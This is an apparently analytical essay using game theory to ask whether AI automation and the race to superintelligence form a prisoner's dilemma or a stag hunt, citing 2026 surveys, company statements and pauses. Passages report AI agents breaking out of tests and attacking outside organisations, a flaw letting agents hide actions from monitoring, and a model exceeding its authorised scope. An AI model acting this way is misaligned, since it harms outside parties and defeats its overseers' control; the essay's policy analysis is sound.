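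We would also expect flat usage from the market-share contest. People have limited time for apps, so developers who produce more of them may only be dividing the same attention differently. It is also possible that many of the additional apps are not worth using. Knowing whether developers with AI tools drew users away from those without them would help distinguish these explanations.

### What flat profits would mean

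Profits are also ambiguous evidence. If more and more firms used AI agents but no more of them reported higher profits, the cause could be a Red Queen race, a slow start, or a technology with little to offer.

When automation is free in the market-share contest, both firms automate and each earns exactly what it did before, so a survey would find no effect on profits. But if only one firm went back to human work, its profit would fall from 50 to 33.3. Average profits across an industry are therefore a poor measure of the pressure on each firm to keep automating.

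Comparing firms is more informative. If firms are in a Red Queen race, those that automate should gain at the expense of those that don't, and the gain should fade as rivals catch up. If adoption is merely slow, early users should show little advantage until they have reorganised their work, and profits should rise later. If the technology brings no benefit, users should gain nothing, even over firms without it, and some should eventually give it up. The comparison is difficult because well-run firms may adopt AI earlier and would have done better anyway.

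If competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers through lower prices, profits can stay flat while the public gains a good deal. Firms might then regret the race even though nobody else has reason to.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose falling profits alongside mass layoffs as the sign of their demand effect, since technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. But the market-share contest at k = 10 also cuts each firm's profit from 50 to 40 without any loss of demand, and those firms could also be laying off workers. Total sales would distinguish the two explanations, because sales fall in the layoff model but stay at 100 in the contest.

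Developers who used AI released more software than similar developers who did not, which is some evidence against the view that AI brings no benefit. This evidence does not show whether they earned more.

### Handing over a task and handing over a decision

A firm can automate a task, such as writing code, while a person still makes the decision about whether that code goes into a product. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends mainly on whether firms automate decisions, and there is much less evidence about that than about tasks.

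The best evidence concerns code review. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can examine before the change is added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company with a "2x mandate", a management drive to double output. AI came to write about 90 per cent of pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Late in the period, the company began to let AI approve some changes automatically.

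People still checked the rest. AI-written requests received about 9 per cent more human comments than others and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance. The company kept up by letting some work bypass human reviewers rather than by making the reviewers faster.

The evidence from open-source projects is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. But it was already only about 50 per cent for this group in early 2024, before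 such agents were in use, so part of the difference between them and other contributors has another cause.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for pull requests by people working without AI.

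These studies show that human review can lapse when AI produces more than people can check, but not that competition was the cause. In the company study, the pressure came from management, and volunteers on open-source projects may skip a review because they are busy. Code also suits automation because tests catch many mistakes and developers can reverse a bad change, so the results may not apply to hiring, lending or strategy.

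Even so, the production formula suggests that the pressure to hand human decisions to AI could grow, because the more tasks a firm automates, the more it stands to gain by removing the person who approves the results. Once coding has increased 2.8 times, doubling it again would add about 1 per cent to output, while doubling the capacity of the human part would add 83 per cent.

The market-share contest shows how this could change the game. Suppose both firms have already automated the work, and human approval reduces a firm's effectiveness by a tenth. Dropping approval then gains a firm 2.6. If the mistakes that approval would have caught reduce its payoff by 5, keeping approval is dominant, and an honest adviser would recommend it without knowing anything about the rival. Now suppose AI becomes so fast that waiting for approval halves a firm's effectiveness. Dropping approval then gains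 16.7. With the same loss from mistakes, T is 61.7, R is 50, P is 45 and S is 33.3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma even though AI makes no fewer mistakes than before.

Owners can stop approving an AI system's decisions and still keep control. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that a person could compete by letting AI systems run a business with no oversight and still own the profits. An owner who doesn't approve individual decisions but can replace the system at any time loses very little speed, so competition gives the owner little reason to surrender that power. The power is less useful, however, if nobody at the firm still understands the work well enough to notice when to use it.

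## How large are the prize for leading and the harm that all share?

In the market-share contest, modest changes in costs turned one game into another. Which game describes the race to build AI is just as sensitive to the quantities in the RAND model: the value of first place (A), the value of second place (B), the chance that a restrained side still comes first (x), and the shared harm from racing (c). The evidence on how long companies hold a lead is much better than the evidence on the harm.

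### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

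Companies kept the lead for longer than this suggests, because they often overtook their own models. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, first place passed between companies only nine times from March 2023 to June 2026. OpenAI held it for about 86 per cent of that period, while Google's two spells lasted 16 and 23 days. The lead could still be very small. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it led by 0.8 points, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores and about three weeks' progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

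Other competitors are months behind. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up once its score was not significantly worse than the closed model's. If it had to score higher, the average lag would be six months. The true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their most capable systems.

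Close competition may also limit the commercial prize. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong argues that if the top model's lead over the rest has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, the market is no longer winner-take-all. He may be right, but the percentages are weak evidence if they compare index scores. The index has an arbitrary zero point, so adding 100 to every score would shrink the percentages even if the models stayed the same.

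### How much speed helps

We cannot infer x from past leads, because nobody knows which companies were holding back. It depends on how long a delay is relative to the uncertainty in finishing dates. Suppose two rivals would on average finish at the same time, and the gap between their finishing dates follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 months. If one of them delays by three months, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 to 40 per cent. If the standard deviation is only three months, the same delay cuts its chance to 16 per cent.

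A short delay therefore does little harm to a side's chances while the finish is far off and hard to predict, and much more once both sides can see it coming. A side with a lead can also wait for a time without falling behind. Chinese models have never been less than four months behind, so the United States could have paused for almost four months at any time since 2023 and still been ahead, provided that China did not speed up in response.

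Hurrying may also be less useful than it looks. Abraham and colleagues mention that accelerated development could cause minor accidents, leading to a public backlash that stalls the country that was hurrying. That would raise x and so reduce the gain from racing.

### Would the first superintelligence bring lasting dominance?

A lead of a few months matters little in a market where the second-best product still sells. It could matter far more if the first superintelligence let its owner stop anyone else from building one. Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for complete world domination.

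*Against racing to AGI* reconstructs the case for expecting a prize for leading. Systems that can do most human work would speed up economic and technological progress, and a large enough lead in both would become a military lead. AI systems might also take over AI research, so that each generation built the next one faster.

Because of that last step, commercial data cannot settle the matter. Suppose a country is seven months ahead when its AI systems begin to speed up research tenfold, and its rival gets the same speed-up only on reaching the same level. In those seven months, the leader will make almost six years of progress at the old pace. The short leads of 2023 to 2026 all predate any such speed-up and cover only models that companies chose to release.

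The paper grants this case for part of its argument and then gives several reasons to doubt it:

- **The size of the lead.** Proponents tend to imagine a level of AI that dominates everything below it. But a country might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15, instead of one level ahead.
- **Slow conversion into force.** Past general-purpose technologies did not quickly produce military dominance. Military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.
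- **Cheap imitation.** If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than moving ahead. A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's, which developers call distillation.
- **Theft.** On a five-level scale of security, where level 5 can withstand the most capable states, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Reaching level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months.
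- **Attack.** A state about to be left behind could sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them.

Imitation and theft raise B, because the second country ends up with a similar system. Attack lowers the value of first place, but it also adds to the harm. The argument from theft seems the strongest for now, since it holds even if AI research accelerates. But a thief also needs the skill to improve the stolen model and enough computing power to run it on a large scale.

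The paper leaves the question open. It accepts that better training algorithms could produce large leads, especially if each improvement makes the next easier to find. But even a winner with a well-controlled system would face possible war, misuse and social breakdown, which would limit how it could use its advantage.

Being second could even be better than being first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a possible second-mover advantage. They also note that the United States may be focusing on building the most advanced models while China focuses on spreading the use of AI. If most of the benefit comes from use, a country a few months behind in development might lose very little.

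### Why haste might add danger, and whether a second racer adds more

*Against racing to AGI* also explains why the speed of development should affect its safety. If racing makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level before more capable ones replace them. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful if nobody can stop after a bad result. The main counterargument is that safety research needs advanced systems, so slower development would slow it too. The paper replies that many remedies are social, such as laws and agreements between states, and that more capable models do little to speed these up.

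It lists five dangers: takeover by a misaligned system, deliberate misuse by whoever controls AI, preventive war, a build-up of disruptions that ends in collapse, and gradual disempowerment. Solving the technical alignment problem would remove only the first. If each danger had an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14 per cent.

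The five dangers also differ in how much a second racer adds to the risk. One reckless developer is enough for a takeover by a misaligned system. Disruption and gradual disempowerment probably grow with every developer and every user who hurries. A preventive war can start even if only one side races, provided the other is frightened enough to attack.

The paper's payoff table does not capture this. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. To account for the dangers, it lowers P from 2 to 1, which leaves racing dominant. Yet most of the dangers would exist even if only one country raced, so T should also fall. If it fell by more than 1, the game would become a stag hunt. The paper adds in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than an opponent's dominance. If P therefore fell below S while T stayed at 4, the game would be chicken. The authors warn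 readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but the order is still that of a prisoner's dilemma, which is the view they are attacking. Their case against racing therefore depends on the claim that one side's haste makes the other more likely to race.

### What surveys of experts measure

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent for three versions and 10 per cent for the other. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 per cent finished the survey, so few can have dropped out because its subject annoyed them.

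Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed its question. Similar answers to four versions of the question show that small changes in wording matter little, but the survey asked for the probability of a disaster in all four, which may itself make disaster seem more plausible. There is also little reason to think that people who build AI systems are good at predicting how those systems will affect society.

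Other surveys ask about different things:

- **What worries researchers.** A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what kept them up at night. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from the answers that existential threats do not. This need not contradict AI Impacts, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about other problems.
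- **Lesser disasters.** The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of predictions) at 70 per cent.
- **Tolerance for risk.** In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global leadership in AI.

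The last survey comes closest to comparing the shared harm with the prize for leading. But an expert who thinks the risk is intolerable might still want to race if China did, so the result does not show whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey.

A 62 per cent chance of an event that kills 50 people has little bearing on a contest for world leadership, because industrial accidents of that size happen without changing national strategy. The estimated probabilities of extinction are lower, but they matter much more because the loss would be so great.

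### Who has borne the damage so far

AI developers publish risk assessments too, but these mostly classify what a model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These classifications don't include a probability of catastrophe or an expected loss for the developer, so they don't provide a value for c.

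Some harm has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face suffered the direct damage, while OpenAI had to deal with an investigation, lost time and political attention, including a Senate inquiry.

The incident shows that a developer can harm outsiders before it releases a product. If two developers do so separately, the second adds more harm. Haste may not have caused the incident, since a developer in no hurry can also misconfigure a test.

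Only harm that a racer suffers or cares about enters its payoffs. Matrix 1 has a gain from racing of 2 and a shared harm of 1. Suppose each racer also causes outsiders an expected loss of 20. If the racers face no liability and don't care about outsiders, the game is still the same prisoner's dilemma. If the law makes each racer pay 15 per cent of the loss it causes, it owes 3 for racing, which is more than the fine of 2 needed to make restraint dominant.

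Liability of 3 thus discourages racing more than a shared harm of 3, which only produced the stag hunt of Matrix 2. A country can avoid liability by restraining, but it still suffers a shared harm if its rival races. Conscience works like liability if a company's directors feel responsible only for damage they cause themselves. If they would be just as distressed by a catastrophe that a rival caused, their concern works like a shared harm.

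No court can collect the payment from a state. Abraham and colleagues add that one country may be better than its rival at passing risks on to others, in which case the two would be playing different games.

### What the numbers imply

The RAND condition compares the gain from racing, g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), with the shared harm. The values below are assumptions chosen to cover the arguments above, with first place set at 100. The low gain represents a market in which second place still pays well, and the high gain is close to the case for dominance.

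| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of second place (B) | 60 | 20 | Near 0 |
| Chance that the restrained side comes first (x) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| **Gain from racing (g)** | **4** | **20** | **40** |
| Risk of catastrophe that racing adds | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Loss in a catastrophe, as a multiple of first place | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| **Shared harm (c)** | **1** | **15** | **90** |

The nine combinations give these games, with the confidence threshold for each stag hunt:

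| | Low harm | Middle harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low gain** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt, 0.27 | Stag hunt, 0.04 |
| **Middle gain** | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt, 0.22 |
| **High gain** | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt, 0.44 |

The middle case is only narrowly a prisoner's dilemma. It would become a stag hunt if the added risk rose from 5 to 7 per cent. Changing any other single quantity to one of its extreme values could also make it a stag hunt. For instance, if second place were worth 60 instead of 20, the gain would fall to 10.

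The harm is more uncertain than the gain, because it varies by a factor of 90 in the table and the gain by a factor of only 10. If the harm is high, the game is a stag hunt even if first place brings near-total dominance. The degree of dominance then affects how confident each side must be that the other will hold back before it does so itself. For example, if defeat were as bad as victory is good (B = −100) and x were 0.1, the gain would be 80 and each side would need to be 89 per cent confident.

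These results assume that a second racer adds no harm. If a second racer added as much harm as the first, the middle case would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint would be the dominant strategy in every cell that is now a stag hunt.

The LessWrong model compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it requires a different risk estimate, the total risk of catastrophe. The AI Impacts survey asked about something closer to this. At the survey's usual median of 5 per cent, the game is a stag hunt only if catastrophe is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. At the 15 per cent that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes, catastrophe must be more than 5.7 times as bad.

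Doubts about dominance lower the threshold by reducing the value of winning. If winning is worth only half as much, a factor of 9 becomes 18 and the threshold falls from 10 to 5.3 per cent, just above the median answer in the survey.

The most important unknown in the LessWrong model is therefore how bad a catastrophe would be compared with winning. Evidence can settle only part of this, because it depends on what the racer values. In the RAND model, the added risk from racing matters about as much, and researchers could investigate it, but none of the surveys described here asked how much a slower pace would reduce the danger. If experts who put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent think slowing down would lower it only to 4 per cent, the added risk is 1 percentage point. A country with the middle gain from racing would then need to consider catastrophe more than 20 times as bad as first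 place is good before the game became a stag hunt.

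## What do AI companies' statements and conduct show about their preferences?

Most of the people who answered those surveys do not decide how fast anyone builds AI. The leaders of AI companies do, and their words and actions in 2026 are another source of evidence on how they compare the prize with the harm. Each game predicts different conduct:

| Game | What a company would offer | What it would do if rivals held back | What it would do if rivals raced |
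|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Support for enforced limits, and promises that it breaks when nobody can see | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | Restraint if others show it too, which it keeps up once it can verify theirs | Restrain | Race |
| Chicken | A public commitment to race | Race | Restrain |
| Deadlock | Refusal, or agreement to terms that change nothing | Race | Race |
| Harmony | Restraint without conditions | Restrain | Restrain |

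A company's conduct can distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt only when its rivals hold back and it could race without being noticed or punished. There was no time in 2026 when all the leading developers verifiably held back, so the evidence on which of the two games applies is indirect.

### Offers with conditions attached

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on safeguards for more capable models, and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This amounts to preferring that both companies race (P) over pausing alone (S) when a rival is close. That preference rules out harmony and chicken in a close race, because in both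 games a company would slow down if its rival did not. It leaves open what Anthropic would do if the close rival paused as well.

Later statements addressed that case. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of an Axios report. A Lawfare article on antitrust law describes a developer's offer to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably did the same. A company in a stag hunt would propose these terms, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might too, because it gives up nothing until somebody accepts the offer.

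In late July more than a thousand employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among them. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if slowing down ever became necessary.

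OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had also helped to shape the wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treated the signatories' admission that no company could slow down alone without losing too much as evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. The admission supports ranking P above S, and the request for tools suggests R above P, but both rankings also hold in a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a company would rather keep racing if its rivals slowed down first, and the signatories did not have to say what their companies would do in that case.

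Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and distinguished what Anthropic would do alone from what it would do only with others. Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access whatever its rivals did. Limits on the speed of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, some of it with government help, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian states. He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination would provide this time without companies losing their commercial advantage. This is an offer of conditional restraint, under which no company would have to accept S.

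The replies differed more than the headlines suggested:

- **Altman** agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He matched the step that Anthropic was taking anyway, and his promise did not include a slower schedule.
- **Elon Musk**, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The first half is a forecast that rivals will race. Someone with stag hunt preferences and little trust could make it, and so could someone who wanted to race anyway.
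- **Demis Hassabis** of Google DeepMind also voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh note.
- **Mark Zuckerberg** of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. This is in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He comes closest to refusing an offer, as a company in a deadlock would. But if he believes that each company will delay a dangerous product for its own sake, he is describing harmony.

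### Would they want a joint halt?

All these offers concern slowing down, not stopping completely. A company could rank a joint slowdown first, a joint race second and a joint halt last.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. The first reason would disappear if every country stopped, but the other two would remain. thezvi's December reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. In the terms used here, the question is whether R is above P when restraint means a halt. If Amodei's answer is no, Anthropic is in a deadlock over a halt,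 whatever its preferences about pacing.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Unlike the February policy, this promise doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it applies to a more extreme case, and only Anthropic's leaders can report whether they have come to that belief. The blogger found no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time if building AI safely is impossible.

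Years earlier, OpenAI had promised in its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that if a value-aligned and safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. A company that did this would be yielding to a leader, as a player in chicken sometimes does, but out of trust in the leader rather than fear of a collision. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, so the promise does little to stop it from racing a competitor it distrusts.

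### What an act has to cost

Calls for a general slowdown are open to Aumann's objection to promises in a stag hunt, because every company would like its rivals to slow down, whether or not it plans to slow down itself.

An act is better evidence of a preference if a player without that preference would lose more by the act than it could gain. In Matrices 1, 2 and 4, a player who intends to race gets 2 more than in a joint race if it first persuades its rival to hold back (T − P). A player in Matrix 2 who sincerely wants joint restraint gets 3 more from it than from a joint race (R − P). Suppose a visible sacrifice would convince the rival. Only the sincere player would benefit from sacrificing 2.5, but both would benefit from sacrificing 0.5, so the rival would learn nothing from the smaller sacrifice.

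Few of the actions taken in 2026 clearly meet this test. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatures on the July letter were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anonymity may show that some employees thought signing was risky, but it also spared them the risk that would have made their signatures convincing.

Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. Because he gave up those options, his departure is good evidence of what he believes. It is weaker evidence of Anthropic's preferences, although he had seen the company from inside.

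Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for its mission. Such sacrifices could be convincing if rivals could check their size. Outsiders could see one of them, Anthropic's refusal of a military arrangement. OpenAI and Google were then negotiating to take it up, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. If so, one company's restraint made the business more attractive to the others, as T above R predicts.

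Employees of the two companies disagreed. They argued in their letter that the government was exploiting each company's fear of what the others would do, and that this could work only "if none of us know where the others stand". That would be true in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that knew its rivals would refuse would be even more eager to accept. A single contract is also a poor guide to the pace of research, because a company that takes the contract shuts the others out, whereas several companies can slow down or speed up together.

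### The pauses from July to October

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after AI agents broke out of tests and attacked outside organisations. A company in a simple prisoner's dilemma would not stop while its rivals raced. The details in the table come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

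| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant for products | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
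| OpenAI, September | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date in the report |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources towards safety in August. These interruptions were real but short. If two equal rivals' finishing dates again differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 12 months, a delay of 11 days lowers a company's chance of coming first from 50 to about 49 per cent. If the standard deviation is three months, the chance falls to about 45 per cent. With first place worth 8 more than second, as in the example behind Matrix 1, the delay lowers the company's expected payoff by about 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

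A company would pause for repairs, whatever its rivals did, if it expected to lose more by continuing to train without them. Another break-in could lead to lawsuits, a stolen model or new regulation. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might claim damages. The same company can therefore be in a harmony game over 11 days of repairs and in a prisoner's dilemma over a year's delay. The pauses show that companies sometimes stop despite competition, but not that a company would give up a large part of its lead.

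The terms of the September pause also suggest that OpenAI was not playing a stag hunt, since a company in a stag hunt would have made its restart depend on what its rivals were doing. OpenAI paused because of its own incident and restarted when it was satisfied with its repairs. It had set teams of agents to try to escape, fixed the flaws they found and barred the models from the internet.

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October. A rival that had paused in response to OpenAI's pause and relied on public announcements would have held back alone for three weeks. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for the delay and had not promised to stay paused, but rivals can rely very little on a pause that can end without an announcement.

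Outside checks were incomplete too. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This probably cost the company some revenue, though a model that exceeds its instructions would also have been risky to sell. A company can still use a model for research while withholding it from customers, so this kind of restraint, which Musk also proposed, does not necessarily slow the race. It could even make joint pacing harder by lengthening the lag between development and release, which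 matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Were the promises about evaluators kept?

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic acted on its promise within about a month. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio,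 which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, still needs approval to publish.

The first large test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

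Opinions differ on whether this counts as keeping the promise. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, written after the October announcement, concludes that Anthropic kept it. By December the blogger thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had entirely kept its promise, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic seems to have largely kept its promise of access, but readers outside the company got much less than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. Less public detail is available about what OpenAI has provided.

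The redactions are not necessarily bad for restraint, since rivals need to know whether Anthropic is complying with a limit more than how far ahead it is. But by November the companies had no common speed limit. Amodei was still proposing one, as part of legislation that would also require audits and embedded evaluators, though he wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Evaluators could report on safety practices and the speed of research, but they could not yet certify that any company was holding back.

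Companies may also see evaluators as a substitute for restraint. According to CNA, the industry presents evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. That would explain why companies agreed so easily. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures limits speed, so a company in any of the five games could sign.

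### Reputation, share sales, cartels and capture

Amodei describes one self-interested reason for a company to be cautious. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media can have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top".

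If he is right, a practice such as admitting evaluators can benefit a company on balance by attracting better recruits, so each company has a selfish reason to adopt it first. The companies would then be in a harmony game over that practice, but not necessarily over speed, since a company that slows down may lose the same recruits to a competitor with a more advanced model.

A less flattering explanation for the warnings is that they help AI companies sell shares. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus and that xAI had raised $20 billion. Warnings about powerful models can advertise those models, and a reputation for caution may reassure investors. But investors who pay for rapid growth may dislike a chief executive's call for slower progress. The timing of the warnings fits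 this explanation but doesn't confirm it. The explanation will look weaker if Anthropic goes public and then keeps asking for limits that would reduce its sales.

A cartel would also want everyone to slow down. Its members could spend less on research and keep selling their existing models at good prices, though each would be tempted to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A request for legal permission to coordinate is therefore as consistent with this motive as with a fear of catastrophe.

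Antitrust law makes the two motives harder to tell apart. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal under which developers would stop if a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, names it as a particular obstacle. The proposal has four versions, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal requirement. The Lawfare article argues that a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies that want a private agreement might not dare to discuss it, and companies that don't want one can use the law as an excuse. The lack of such an agreement is therefore weak evidence of deadlock.

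The terms of an agreement between the companies would reveal more about their motives. A cartel would want to restrict sales of current models, keep prices up and avoid outside supervision. Companies worried about catastrophe could leave prices and current products alone, limit only the training of more capable systems, and let a regulator supervise.

Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. The Code reproduces a post that defends Anthropic against this charge. The post says that Anthropic supported SB 53, a Californian law that exempts developers below $500 million, and that the company's preferred version of pacing would slow the very best models without constraining those catching up. Such a rule would shrink the leaders' advantage, which a company seeking protection would want to keep.

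That is a good answer about small American competitors, but it is less complete about companies that follow the leaders cheaply. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter supporting open-weight models, and that Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights, and Amodei says he worries about misuse and authoritarian power. But whatever the motive, a ban on distillation would also protect Anthropic's lead. In the RAND model, it would lower the value of second place, which increases the gain from racing.

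## What do the United States and China prefer, and does each read the other correctly?

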